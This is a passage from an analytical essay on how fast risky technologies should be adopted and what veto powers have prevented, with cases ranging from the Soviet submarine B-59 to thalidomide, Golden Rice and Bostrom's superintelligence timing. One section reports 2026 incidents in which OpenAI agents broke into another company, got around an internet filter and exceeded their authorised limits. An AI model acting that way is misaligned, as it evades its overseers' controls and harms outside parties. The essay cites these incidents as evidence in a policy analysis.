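A new technology used across an economy need not be refused or approved all at once. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast such a technology should spread, with AI as their main example. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster will come at an unpredictable time, and from then on the technology does harm wherever people use it, in proportion to its quality. Some sectors can switch back after the disaster, but others cannot.

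Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the danger exists. A planner who cares only about averages decides when each sector should switch. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the planner should switch a sector when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, so the left-hand side is the gain from using the new one now. On the right, μ is the current probability that the danger exists, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it does, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck: the old technology's output, plus the amount by which the new technology's harm exceeds what that technology produces. δ is the new technology's harm per unit of quality. Dividing by ρ − g, where ρ is the discount rate, converts a yearly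 amount that grows at rate g into a present value.

The planner should start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm and add others as μ falls. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once the planner is fairly sure the technology is safe.

Faster growth can call for slower adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman compare a new technology that grows at 2.6% a year with one that grows at 3.8%, using a discount rate of 4%. The planner values the harm from being stuck with a technology by dividing the yearly harm by the discount rate minus the growth rate. This divisor is 1.4% for the slower-growing technology and 0.2% for the faster one, so the same yearly harm counts seven times as much for the faster one. The faster-growing technology also has larger benefits, but most of them lie far in the future, and a sector that switches a few years later will still get them. A short delay therefore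 gives up little of the benefit while protecting against a large harm.

In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance of danger at the start, and any disaster comes after 20 years on average. Each sector has an even chance of being stuck, and the harm is between one and five times the sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years for the slower-growing technology and almost 60 for the faster-growing one. Because the faster-growing technology soon offers larger gains, it should enter its first sectors in about year 9 by the paper's formula, compared with year 18 for the slower-growing one. It falls behind shortly after year 20.

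These dates rest on guesses, and the authors acknowledge that the numbers are uncertain. They took the 20% from a survey in which AI experts put existential risk at about 10%, and doubled it to include lesser harms. A harm of five times a sector's output is also far smaller than the end of civilization. Although their timetable doesn't apply to larger harms, their reason for caution should.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because each bears only part of the harm it causes. One remedy is to ban the technology until a certain date in the sectors where it could do the most harm, and leave other sectors free to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in the basic version of the model, some ban of this kind is better than no regulation. A council with only the power to block could impose such a ban, since it is a refusal with an end date.

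Their argument for delay assumes that people learn about the danger over time, however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where people are more likely to notice a harm the more they use AI. If they can also withdraw AI once they notice the harm, learning by doing favours faster adoption. Suppose AI has a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does 3 of damage in each. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below one in three. If full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, adoption is worthwhile if the chance is below one in two. Between these two thresholds, the planner accepts an average loss in the first period to learn whether to continue.

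If nobody can withdraw AI once it is in use, the chance to learn affects optimistic and pessimistic planners differently. An optimist who would have adopted AI everywhere without that chance should hold some of it back. A pessimist who would have refused it altogether may do better to allow a little and watch what happens.

Gans expects laboratory tests to work best when conditions in use resemble the test, as they often do for medicines and building materials. They are less useful when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once millions of people use it. Gans is mostly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, from which a society can recover and learn. With an irreversible catastrophe, people would observe the harm too late to use the lesson, so early use would help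 only if smaller accidents came first and people recognised them as warnings.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

The case for waiting relies on probabilities, which the council may not have. The precautionary principle is a rule in international law for acting without them. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment and development, contains a mild version. Under this version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions require caution until somebody has shown that an activity is safe.

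In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) considers the mild version sensible, but he objects that the strong version forbids refusal as well as action. Suppose the council must reject anything that might do serious harm until somebody proves it safe. It can't approve the soil-cleaning bacterium, which might escape and damage other land. But leaving the farmland polluted might also do serious harm, and nobody has proved that safe either, so the rule forbids both choices and doesn't help the council decide.

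One reply is that a mistaken approval is more permanent than a mistaken refusal. If the council refuses the bacterium today, it can approve it next year, but it cannot recall the bacterium after approving it. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, bases a narrower principle on this difference. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. The option has a price, so the principle does not forbid everything. In the reservoir case, the price is 10 and the council should pay up to 15. The reply fails if refusing also permanently rules out a choice.

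Every loss is in some sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction, so the word needs care. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, distinguishes losing flexibility from losing something unique. A country that builds the wrong power station loses flexibility, since it can't get its money back, but it can build another. Human extinction would be a loss of both kinds.

Sunstein has a second principle for catastrophes, which calls for special precautions against the worst case. He gives three grounds for it in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Sometimes nobody can put a probability on the worst case. The first two are reasons to correct for human error, so they would apply less to a council that already took catastrophes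 seriously.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under three strict conditions. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they could not accept. The bacterium might meet these conditions if the country has plenty of other farmland, but a vaccination programme during a deadly epidemic would not, because people care a great deal about what they would gain from it.

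Gardiner also counts only realistic outcomes. Without that limit, somebody could always imagine a disaster that would follow from refusing, and the principle would again forbid everything. Hopster notes that other philosophers impose similar limits, including Henry Shue, who calls his an "anti-paranoia requirement". But nobody yet knows that the bacterium would ruin soils everywhere, so a council that considered only realistic outcomes might wrongly dismiss that danger.

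Some critics doubt that one rule can cover all sensible precautions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several practices used in navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle, and that nobody can rank them from weak to strong. Others would give worst cases more weight without letting them decide everything. Lara Buchak, in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), thinks that aversion to risk supports precaution better than aversion to unknown probabilities.

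Avoiding risk is a separate reason for refusing, and it applies even when the council has nothing to learn by waiting. Approving the reservoir leads to a total of either 30 or −20, with equal chances. A council that gave the bad outcome a weight of 60% instead of 50% would value the reservoir at 0 instead of 5 and be indifferent between approving it and refusing it for good. This reason also lasts longer than quasi-option value, which disappears once the laboratory has learned all it can. If some doubt remains at that point, a council that gives extra weight to the worst case may still refuse.

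Another reply to the charge of paralysis limits precaution to dangers that could spread through a whole system. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty* defends a version that separates global risks from local ones. Under that version, the council can refuse the bacterium because polluted farmland is a local harm, while ruined soils everywhere would be a global one. If the pollution were also spreading and could ruin soils everywhere, precaution would again count against both choices. The council would then have to estimate how likely each disaster is and how long it could wait before one could no longer be stopped.

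## What blocking powers have prevented so far

Legislatures, naval officers, governments and companies have all had blocking powers, but we can only judge what those powers prevented by estimating what would have happened without them. Economic losses are the easiest to study because there are many countries to compare, and only some have rulers who need anyone's consent.

### Rulers who need consent

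Political scientists call the limits on what a ruler can do alone "executive constraint." A common measure, from the Polity data set, runs from 1, where the ruler faces no regular limits, to 7, where another body such as a legislature has at least as much power as the ruler. It is only a rough measure of blocking power, because a country scores higher if its legislature can refuse a tax, but also if its legislature writes the laws itself, which is directive power.

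A ruler who needs consent finds it harder to seize a factory or change the rules overnight, so investors have less reason to move their money abroad at the first sign of trouble. In *Institutional causes, macroeconomic symptoms*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2003) tested whether countries with weak institutions, including weak limits on their rulers, had more volatile growth and worse crises after the Second World War. A crisis can also weaken a legislature, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so they used the death rates of Europeans in former colonies more than a century ago. Where many Europeans died of disease, few settled, and the colonisers tended to set up governments that extracted wealth and answered to nobody locally. Those institutions often outlasted colonial rule. A recent crisis can't have caused those old deaths, so if the deaths predict crises, weak institutions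 are a plausible explanation.

The former colonies with high death rates were much more volatile and more prone to crises. Inflation, budget deficits and badly set exchange rates did not seem to be the main link between weak institutions and instability.

This method works only if the old death rates affect modern economies solely through institutions. Edward Glaeser and colleagues objected in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004) that European settlers also brought their education and skills, which might explain the difference. They added that the executive constraint score measures how rulers have recently behaved, so a dictator who chooses to be moderate can look constrained. In 2012 David Albouy criticised the death rates themselves, noting that 36 of the 64 countries in the original data set had rates borrowed from other countries.

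Cox and Weingast (2018), in *Executive Constraint, Political Stability, and Economic Growth*, studied a more specific kind of loss: economies often shrink or stagnate when one leader replaces another, especially if the change is violent. Using data from 1850 to 2005, they compared these downturns across countries and years. They separated a leader's accountability to the legislature from accountability to voters, since a country can have one without the other. Chicago Policy Review's *The Politics of Economic Growth and Stability* (2015) gives the examples of Cuba in 1910, which had elections but few checks on its president, and late nineteenth-century Britain, a monarchy with a strong parliament.

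Accountability to the legislature made the downturns significantly milder, while accountability to voters did not. (A statistically significant effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be small.) This fits the protection account quite well, because one institution's power over another limited the damage, rather than the public's power to choose its leader. But countries with strong legislatures also differ from others in many ways that a statistical model may not capture.

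Milder downturns don't show that the legislatures blocked the right things. Suppose a ruler is equally likely to choose one of four policies, worth −9, 0, 3 and 10, and a blocked policy counts as 0. With no blocking, the average is 1. A legislature that blocks only the worst policy raises the average to 3.25. A legislature that blocks both the worst and the best makes the economy much steadier but lowers the average to 0.75. To tell these two legislatures apart, a researcher needs to know average growth as well as how much growth varies.

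Besley and Mueller, in *Volatility and Political Institutions*, model how constraints can affect growth and fit the model to data from many countries. Growth is less volatile where constraints are strong. *Institutions Volatility and Investment*, which covers Dutch investment abroad between 1983 and 2012, suggests that foreign investors respond to this stability. But van Noort (2017), in *Causes and Effects of Private Property Rights Security*, re-examined the evidence on prosperity and found that stronger constraints were not correlated with higher incomes or faster growth. This may be because legislatures stop good policies as well as bad ones, or because they have little effect on growth either way.

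Prosperity may also produce constraints on rulers. *Endogenous Parliaments* (2019) traces European parliaments and city sizes from 1200 to 1900 and concludes that the growth of towns drove both economic development and those constraints. If so, strong parliaments and strong economies would occur together even where the parliaments prevented nothing.

Results can also change as researchers revise their methods. The January 2025 draft of the working paper *Executive Constraints* links legislative limits on rulers to more private investment, and electoral limits to better living conditions. An earlier draft linked legislative limits to lower income per person.

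Blocking power may be less useful once a crisis has started, because recovery can depend on changing policy quickly. Hicken, Satyanath and Sergenti compared how 44 countries' economies recovered after forced currency devaluations. The breadth of the group a leader had to answer to predicted recovery more reliably than obstacles to changing policy, such as several bodies each holding a veto. Adding veto holders doesn't always make a country safer, and it didn't in Poland when a single deputy could block the parliament.

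These studies moderately support the claim that limits on rulers make economic crises milder, and more weakly support the claim that they make countries richer. But a country can recover from even a severe recession, so the claim that these limits prevent irreversible catastrophes needs other evidence.

### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers in the western Atlantic found a Soviet submarine, B-59. They dropped practice depth charges and hand grenades to signal that it should surface. The American crews didn't know that one of B-59's torpedoes had a nuclear warhead.

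In the popular version of the story, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire that torpedo: the captain, Valentin Savitsky; the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov; and Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade. Savitsky and Maslennikov wanted to fire, but Arkhipov refused, preventing a nuclear war. If accurate, this would be a very clear example of a blocking power averting a catastrophe.

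American naval records confirm that the destroyers chased the submarine, dropped the explosives, and saw it surface that evening. The only accounts of what happened on board are the crew's recollections. In the best-known account, Vadim Orlov, who led the team that intercepted radio signals, recalled that the submarine was stiflingly hot, that the crew had lost contact with Moscow, and that Savitsky thought war might already have begun and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. According to Orlov, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not describe a vote that Arkhipov won by refusing.

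Arkhipov gave his account at a conference in 1997, and the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published an English translation in 2022. He described a dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew just above it, shone searchlights and fired their guns. He thought a captain could easily have mistaken this for an attack and dived to fight back. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, doubted that Savitsky had ever come close to firing.

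The officers also disagreed about the rules for using the torpedo. Some remembered needing a coded order from Moscow, while others remembered spoken instructions before departure that gave the captains more freedom. It is unclear whether Arkhipov had a formal right to refuse. He may simply have been a respected officer whom the captain trusted.

If Arkhipov only persuaded Savitsky, the episode is better evidence for having a second senior officer present than for giving that officer a veto. It is encouraging that, on Orlov's account, the consultation went well even though both men had the same poor information and were under the same strain, conditions in which a second judge should help least.

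Even if Savitsky had fired, a nuclear war might not have followed. Nobody can reliably estimate the odds, but suppose that without Arkhipov there was a one in five chance of a launch, and that a launch had an even chance of leading to nuclear war. His presence would then have removed a one in ten chance of war. This would still be an extraordinary achievement, but a smaller one than the popular story credits him with.

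### The Security Council veto

Article 27 of the UN Charter lets each permanent member of the Security Council veto any decision except those on procedure. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China explained the rule in a joint statement at the 1945 San Francisco conference, where delegates wrote the Charter. They argued that even a modest Council decision could start a chain of events that ended in military action, and that the great powers, which would provide most of the force, could not be expected to act on a decision they had opposed.

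Supporters of the veto also argued that enforcing a resolution against a great power could itself start a world war. Without the veto, there might also have been no United Nations. The American senator Tom Connally told delegates from smaller countries that if they defeated the veto, they would also be tearing up the Charter, and he tore up a copy in front of them. The United States never joined the earlier League of Nations, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939.

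The Korean War shows what can happen when a great power is not present to use its veto. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, so it could not block the resolutions calling on members to help South Korea. An American-led force under the UN flag then went to war against a Soviet ally, and Soviet pilots secretly fought against that force. This supports the worry of 1945, since the Council had become one side in a conflict between great powers. But the conflict didn't become a world war, and the United States might well have fought in Korea without the UN's approval.

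No general war between great powers has broken out since 1945, but the veto probably deserves little of the credit. Nuclear weapons gave governments a separate reason to avoid such a war. The veto can block only the Security Council's decisions, so it did not prevent the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 or the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022. At most, it prevents wars that the Council would otherwise authorise or make worse, and keeps powerful rivals in an organisation where they can negotiate.

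Critics object that this protection harms people whom the great powers are unwilling to help. Russia vetoed more than a dozen resolutions on the Syrian civil war. In 2014 it and China blocked a resolution that would have referred the war to the International Criminal Court, although the other thirteen Security Council members voted for it. The United States has repeatedly vetoed resolutions demanding a ceasefire in Gaza. In each case, the default outcome without a resolution was continued war and more deaths.

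It is also hard to know how many lives a vetoed resolution would have saved. Referring a case to a court does not stop an army, and the countries that voted for a resolution might not have enforced it. In April 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Council voted unanimously to withdraw most of its peacekeepers. Abolishing the veto would not have changed that result, because nobody used it.

France and Mexico proposed in 2015 that permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Since 2022 the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, has met to debate each new veto. These debates make a veto more embarrassing but don't overturn it.

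A rough calculation shows why both sides can find their view reasonable. Suppose the veto allows atrocities to kill 500,000 more people each decade, and a nuclear war between great powers would kill 500 million. The veto would then save lives on average if it lowered the chance of such a war in any given decade by more than 0.1 percentage points. Eighty years is far too short a record to show whether it does.

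### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training that was preparing its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, on 3 September.

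On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and, by 25 September, announced that it was pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) attributes the pause to this incident, while *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) links it to incidents during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

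Shortly afterwards, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In the first week of October, it was too early to know how long the September pause would last or whether OpenAI would release a safer version.

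The reasons for these refusals are better documented than the events on B-59, because OpenAI had seen its agents break their limits. It is less clear what the refusals prevented. An agent that contacts a chatbot without permission is far from an irreversible catastrophe, and so is a model that sometimes exceeds its instructions. The August pause didn't solve the underlying problem, since another agent got past its restrictions about three weeks after the largest run was allowed to start. But the pause may have prevented worse incidents or given OpenAI time to notice the next one.

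In these cases, OpenAI both proposed the releases and held the power to block them. It knew more about its models than an outsider would, but it stood to lose money by blocking a release and could change its mind at any time. A shelved model still exists, and the company can use it internally. One company's decision also doesn't stop another from releasing a similar model. Competing developers resemble the market that Sah and Stiglitz described, in which a second firm can approve what the first has rejected.

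### Disasters that did not happen

If the council refuses the soil-cleaning bacterium, soils elsewhere will stay healthy whether or not the bacterium was dangerous. The council's supporters and critics therefore can't use what happened afterwards to settle whether it prevented a catastrophe or wasted a useful invention.

Sometimes we can see what a block prevented by looking at countries that made the opposite choice. The American regulator held back the sedative thalidomide, and thousands of babies were born with damaged limbs in countries that sold it. We can't make this comparison for a danger that would affect the whole world. If another country had released the bacterium, the council's refusal would not have protected its own country's soil for long.

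Even when countries make different choices, comparing them can mislead. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that might have misread the new date. Very little went wrong, even in countries that had spent much less, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. But those countries used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, so they may have benefited from work they had not paid for.

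A long period without disaster is also weak evidence that a blocking power works. Suppose that the risk of a great-power nuclear war would be 1% a year without the Security Council veto, and that the veto either halves this risk or does nothing. The chance of avoiding such a war for eighty years is 67% if the veto works and 45% if it doesn't. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now be about 60% confident that the veto works. If the risk without the veto were 0.1% a year, the same eighty years should raise their confidence only to 51%.

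Even this small change may be too generous, since people can only look back on a past they survived. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this leads people to underestimate the risk of extinction. Philosophers disagree about how large this effect is, and it would be weaker for a war that left many survivors.

Smaller failures provide better evidence, because they are common enough to count and people survive to study them. OpenAI could record how often its agents exceed their limits before and after it adds each safeguard. A scientist could test the bacterium in sealed containers of soil to find out whether the council was right to refuse it. The council has no power to order that test, and nobody else has much reason to pay for research on a bacterium that won't be released.

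## The benefits lost when good proposals are refused or delayed

The benefits lost by refusing a project are as hard to see as a prevented disaster. Suppose the AI system proposes a vaccination programme that would save 1,000 people from a disease and kill 10 others through a rare reaction. If the council approves it, doctors can identify the 10 victims, and their families can demand an explanation. If the council refuses, the 1,000 die among many other patients whom the vaccine would not have saved, and nobody can tell which of them it would have saved.

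The council will therefore hear far more about harm it allowed than about benefits it blocked. This gives its members a reason to refuse too often, even if they have no attachment to the status quo. Anyone who later compares the harm they averted with the benefits they blocked will probably underestimate the benefits.

Sometimes the people harmed by a refusal know it. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Many of them already had the disease and knew which drugs they wanted. But people who will fall ill in ten years cannot protest about a drug that no company has developed.

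### Thalidomide and the drugs that never arrived

In September 1960, about a month after Frances Kelsey started working at the FDA, she received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. At the time, a company could start selling a new drug sixty days after applying unless the FDA objected. Kelsey objected that the tests were inadequate and kept asking for more evidence for over a year. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the American company later withdrew its application.

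Regulation (2024), a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that the FDA was still reviewing the drug and might well have approved it, although people often call Kelsey's delay a rejection. If so, the delay had a large quasi-option value, although the information came from harm to families abroad. The delay also didn't protect all Americans. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), reports that doctors had already received more than 2.5 million tablets for "experimental" use. About 20,000 American patients took the drug, and ten babies had deformities as a result.

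Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA gained control over human trials. Congress also removed the time limit after which a company could sell its drug if the FDA had not acted, so companies now had to wait until the FDA made a decision. Applications also grew much longer. According to Seidman, the drug maker Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic ten years later.

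In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what patients lost because of the amendments. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To check whether the number would have fallen anyway, Peltzman used earlier data to relate the number of new drugs to the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. On that basis, he predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop to the amendments.

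Fewer new drugs could still be good for patients if most of the missing ones were useless, but Peltzman concluded that patients had wasted little money on useless new drugs before 1962. He reasoned that doctors would stop prescribing a useless drug once they had tried it, and demand for new drugs in that period was about as strong four years after launch as at the beginning. In Seidman's summary, the amendments saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost patients $300–400 million a year through fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5–10% on drug purchases.

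Much of this loss comes from drugs that never reached the FDA because companies decided they weren't worth the cost of testing. Hamilton liked that a veto could stop bad measures without anyone using it, but it can stop good ones the same way. A count of the council's refusals would miss every project that its demands for evidence had discouraged.

According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, FDA officials and some economists attacked Peltzman's study at Senate hearings, though the agency later began to concede that there was a "drug lag". The study's weakest step is probably the one about waste. Seidman observes that doctors generally learn little from their own experience without large controlled experiments, so steady demand may only mean that nobody had noticed which drugs didn't work. When the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market between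 1938 and 1962, it judged roughly three in ten ineffective.

The drop in new drugs may also have had other causes. Discoveries slowed in other countries during the 1960s, perhaps because chemists had already made the easiest ones. Peltzman had some evidence against this explanation. In 1960 and 1961, slightly more new drugs reached the American market than the British one, but from 1966 to 1971 only about half as many reached the American market as the British. So the amendments probably explain a good part of the drop.

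Critics of the FDA also point out that once the agency approves a drug, doctors may prescribe it for other uses the agency has never assessed. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) treats this as a test of how a less regulated market would work. The test is limited because those drugs have already passed the FDA's safety checks for at least one use.

Peltzman's paper leaves out drug safety, although thalidomide was the reason the amendments passed. He tried to include it in a longer study by comparing an occasional disaster with delays to major medical advances, but Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative. More recently, *Peltzman Revisited* found that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. But delay is unusually harmful in a pandemic, so this is weak evidence for approving ordinary drugs faster. The claim that strict rules deprive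 patients of some useful drugs is much better supported than any dollar estimate of the loss.

### How much risk of a useless drug is worth accepting

Peltzman judged the rules as a whole, but the right standard may differ between diseases. Regulators usually allow a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. Lowering that chance means either running larger trials or rejecting more drugs that work. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the standard that would harm patients least on average.

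Leaving aside what happens during the trial, the expected harm per patient is

½ × c₁ × α + ½ × c₂ × β.

Here α is the chance that a useless drug passes, and β is the chance that an effective one fails. The harm from taking a useless drug is c₁, and the harm from going without an effective one is c₂. The halves come from assuming that the drug is as likely to work as not. The full calculation also sets the trial's size, because a larger trial exposes more people to a drug that may be useless and delays one that may be effective.

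An earlier version of the study, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), explains where the numbers come from. The value of c₁ is 0.07, based on American data on the side effects of medical treatment, on a scale where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death. The value of c₂ is the severity of the disease, which combines deaths and disability among the people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, so missing an effective drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. Prostate cancer scores 0.05, so approving a useless drug is slightly worse than missing an effective one.

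| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 6.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 1.1% |

The 2019 paper gives a range of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the usual standard of 2.5%, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. In the earlier version, the usual standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 leading causes of death and too lenient for prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

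The high figure for pancreatic cancer depends on generous assumptions. If only one drug in ten worked, instead of one in two, the best standard would fall to between 8% and 9% for a trial of the same size. The calculation also counts the full severity of the disease as the loss from missing an effective drug, as if the drug would have cured everyone, but many cancer drugs add only a few months of life. More realistic assumptions would make the best standard stricter for every disease, so the FDA would be too strict in fewer cases and too lenient in more, but no single standard would be right for all diseases.

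The FDA has since issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which can combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. But a statistics blog post, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), expresses some disappointment that the guidance's first approach still starts from the usual error rate.

The council could vary its standard in the same way. It should demand less evidence for a vaccine during a deadly epidemic than for a new sedative, and far more for a bacterium that can't be recalled after its release. Isakov and colleagues' numbers can't be used to set the standard for the bacterium, because a bad drug harms only the people who take it and a regulator can withdraw it.

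### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many young children in places where people eat little besides rice. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over roughly a decade because it had not introduced the crop.

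Their model allows for quasi-option value, so they also calculated how much harm the Indian government would have to believe the rice would do for the wait to make sense. They arrived at a minimum of $199 million a year, which they took as a measure of the opponents' influence.

The figure of 1.4 million rests on the assumptions that farmers could have planted the rice from the early 2000s, that people would have eaten it, and that it would have improved their health as expected. The first assumption is doubtful. The original version, announced in 2000, contained little beta-carotene, and scientists did not report a much richer one until 2005. When Indian researchers later bred one form of the trait into a popular local variety, the plants were stunted and produced little grain. Supporters of the crop reply that strict rules on field trials slowed the breeding. That may be true, but opposition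 to the rice cannot account for the whole loss.

In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial planting. Its Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024 and halted planting until the developers could prove that the rice was safe. The ruling is close to the strong precautionary principle that Sunstein criticised, because it demands proof of safety even though children without enough vitamin A are also in serious danger. Developers applied for approval in Bangladesh in 2017, and years later the government had still not decided. Food regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have accepted the rice as safe to eat, though few people in those countries would benefit from it.

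### Delay for a whole civilization

How much humanity as a whole loses through delay depends heavily on whether one counts people who do not exist yet. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled other star systems. Even by his most cautious estimate, humanity loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives with each second of delay.

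Bostrom concludes from this that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety before speed almost without limit, even though the argument seems to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. If civilization could last for a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk would be as bad as ten million years of delay.

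The argument gives full weight to people who may never exist, and it treats a life a billion years from now as equal to one today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would stop people ageing and keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years, and launching superintelligence would raise it as long as

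(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%.

That is a claim about average lifespan, and Bostrom does not say that people should accept such a risk. He notes that few would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. The threshold also depends on how much longer people would live and how heavily they discount future years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. If it added the full 1,360 years but people discounted future years at 3% a year, the threshold would be about 44%, because most of the added life lies centuries away.

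Launching at once and never launching are not the only choices. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people go on dying at the present rate until the launch, while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. His formula gives these waits in years, without discounting:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
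| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |

Waiting usually gains too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime if safety research is slow, and a short wait is enough if it is fast. In a more detailed version of the model, it is often best to reach the necessary capabilities quickly and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers can learn most from the finished system.

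If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still about 19%. Waiting one more year would lower it by nearly two percentage points, but that isn't worth it for people now alive, because about 2.5% of them would die during that year. The reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* would justify waiting more than 18 million years for the same reduction in risk.

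Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for rushing ahead and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, though it might form part of a more plausible one. Existing people's interests also conflict, since a healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer launch and an 85-year-old probably cannot.

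The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), shows how much the potential gains matter. In one example, a planner must choose how long to use an AI that raises everyone's income by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing human extinction. If a year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in it, and every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the planner should use the AI for 40 years. People would then be about 55 times richer, but there would be a one in three chance that humanity had died out.

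If extra income loses its value faster, so that well-being approaches a ceiling, the planner should stop after four or five years, when the total risk is about 4%. People who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for more money. Bostrom notes that Jones's planner would tolerate much more risk if the AI also reduced deaths from other causes, since a longer life can stay valuable to people who no longer need a higher income. In Bostrom's own model, where the gain is mostly extra years of life, a moderate aversion to risk lengthens the best wait only somewhat.

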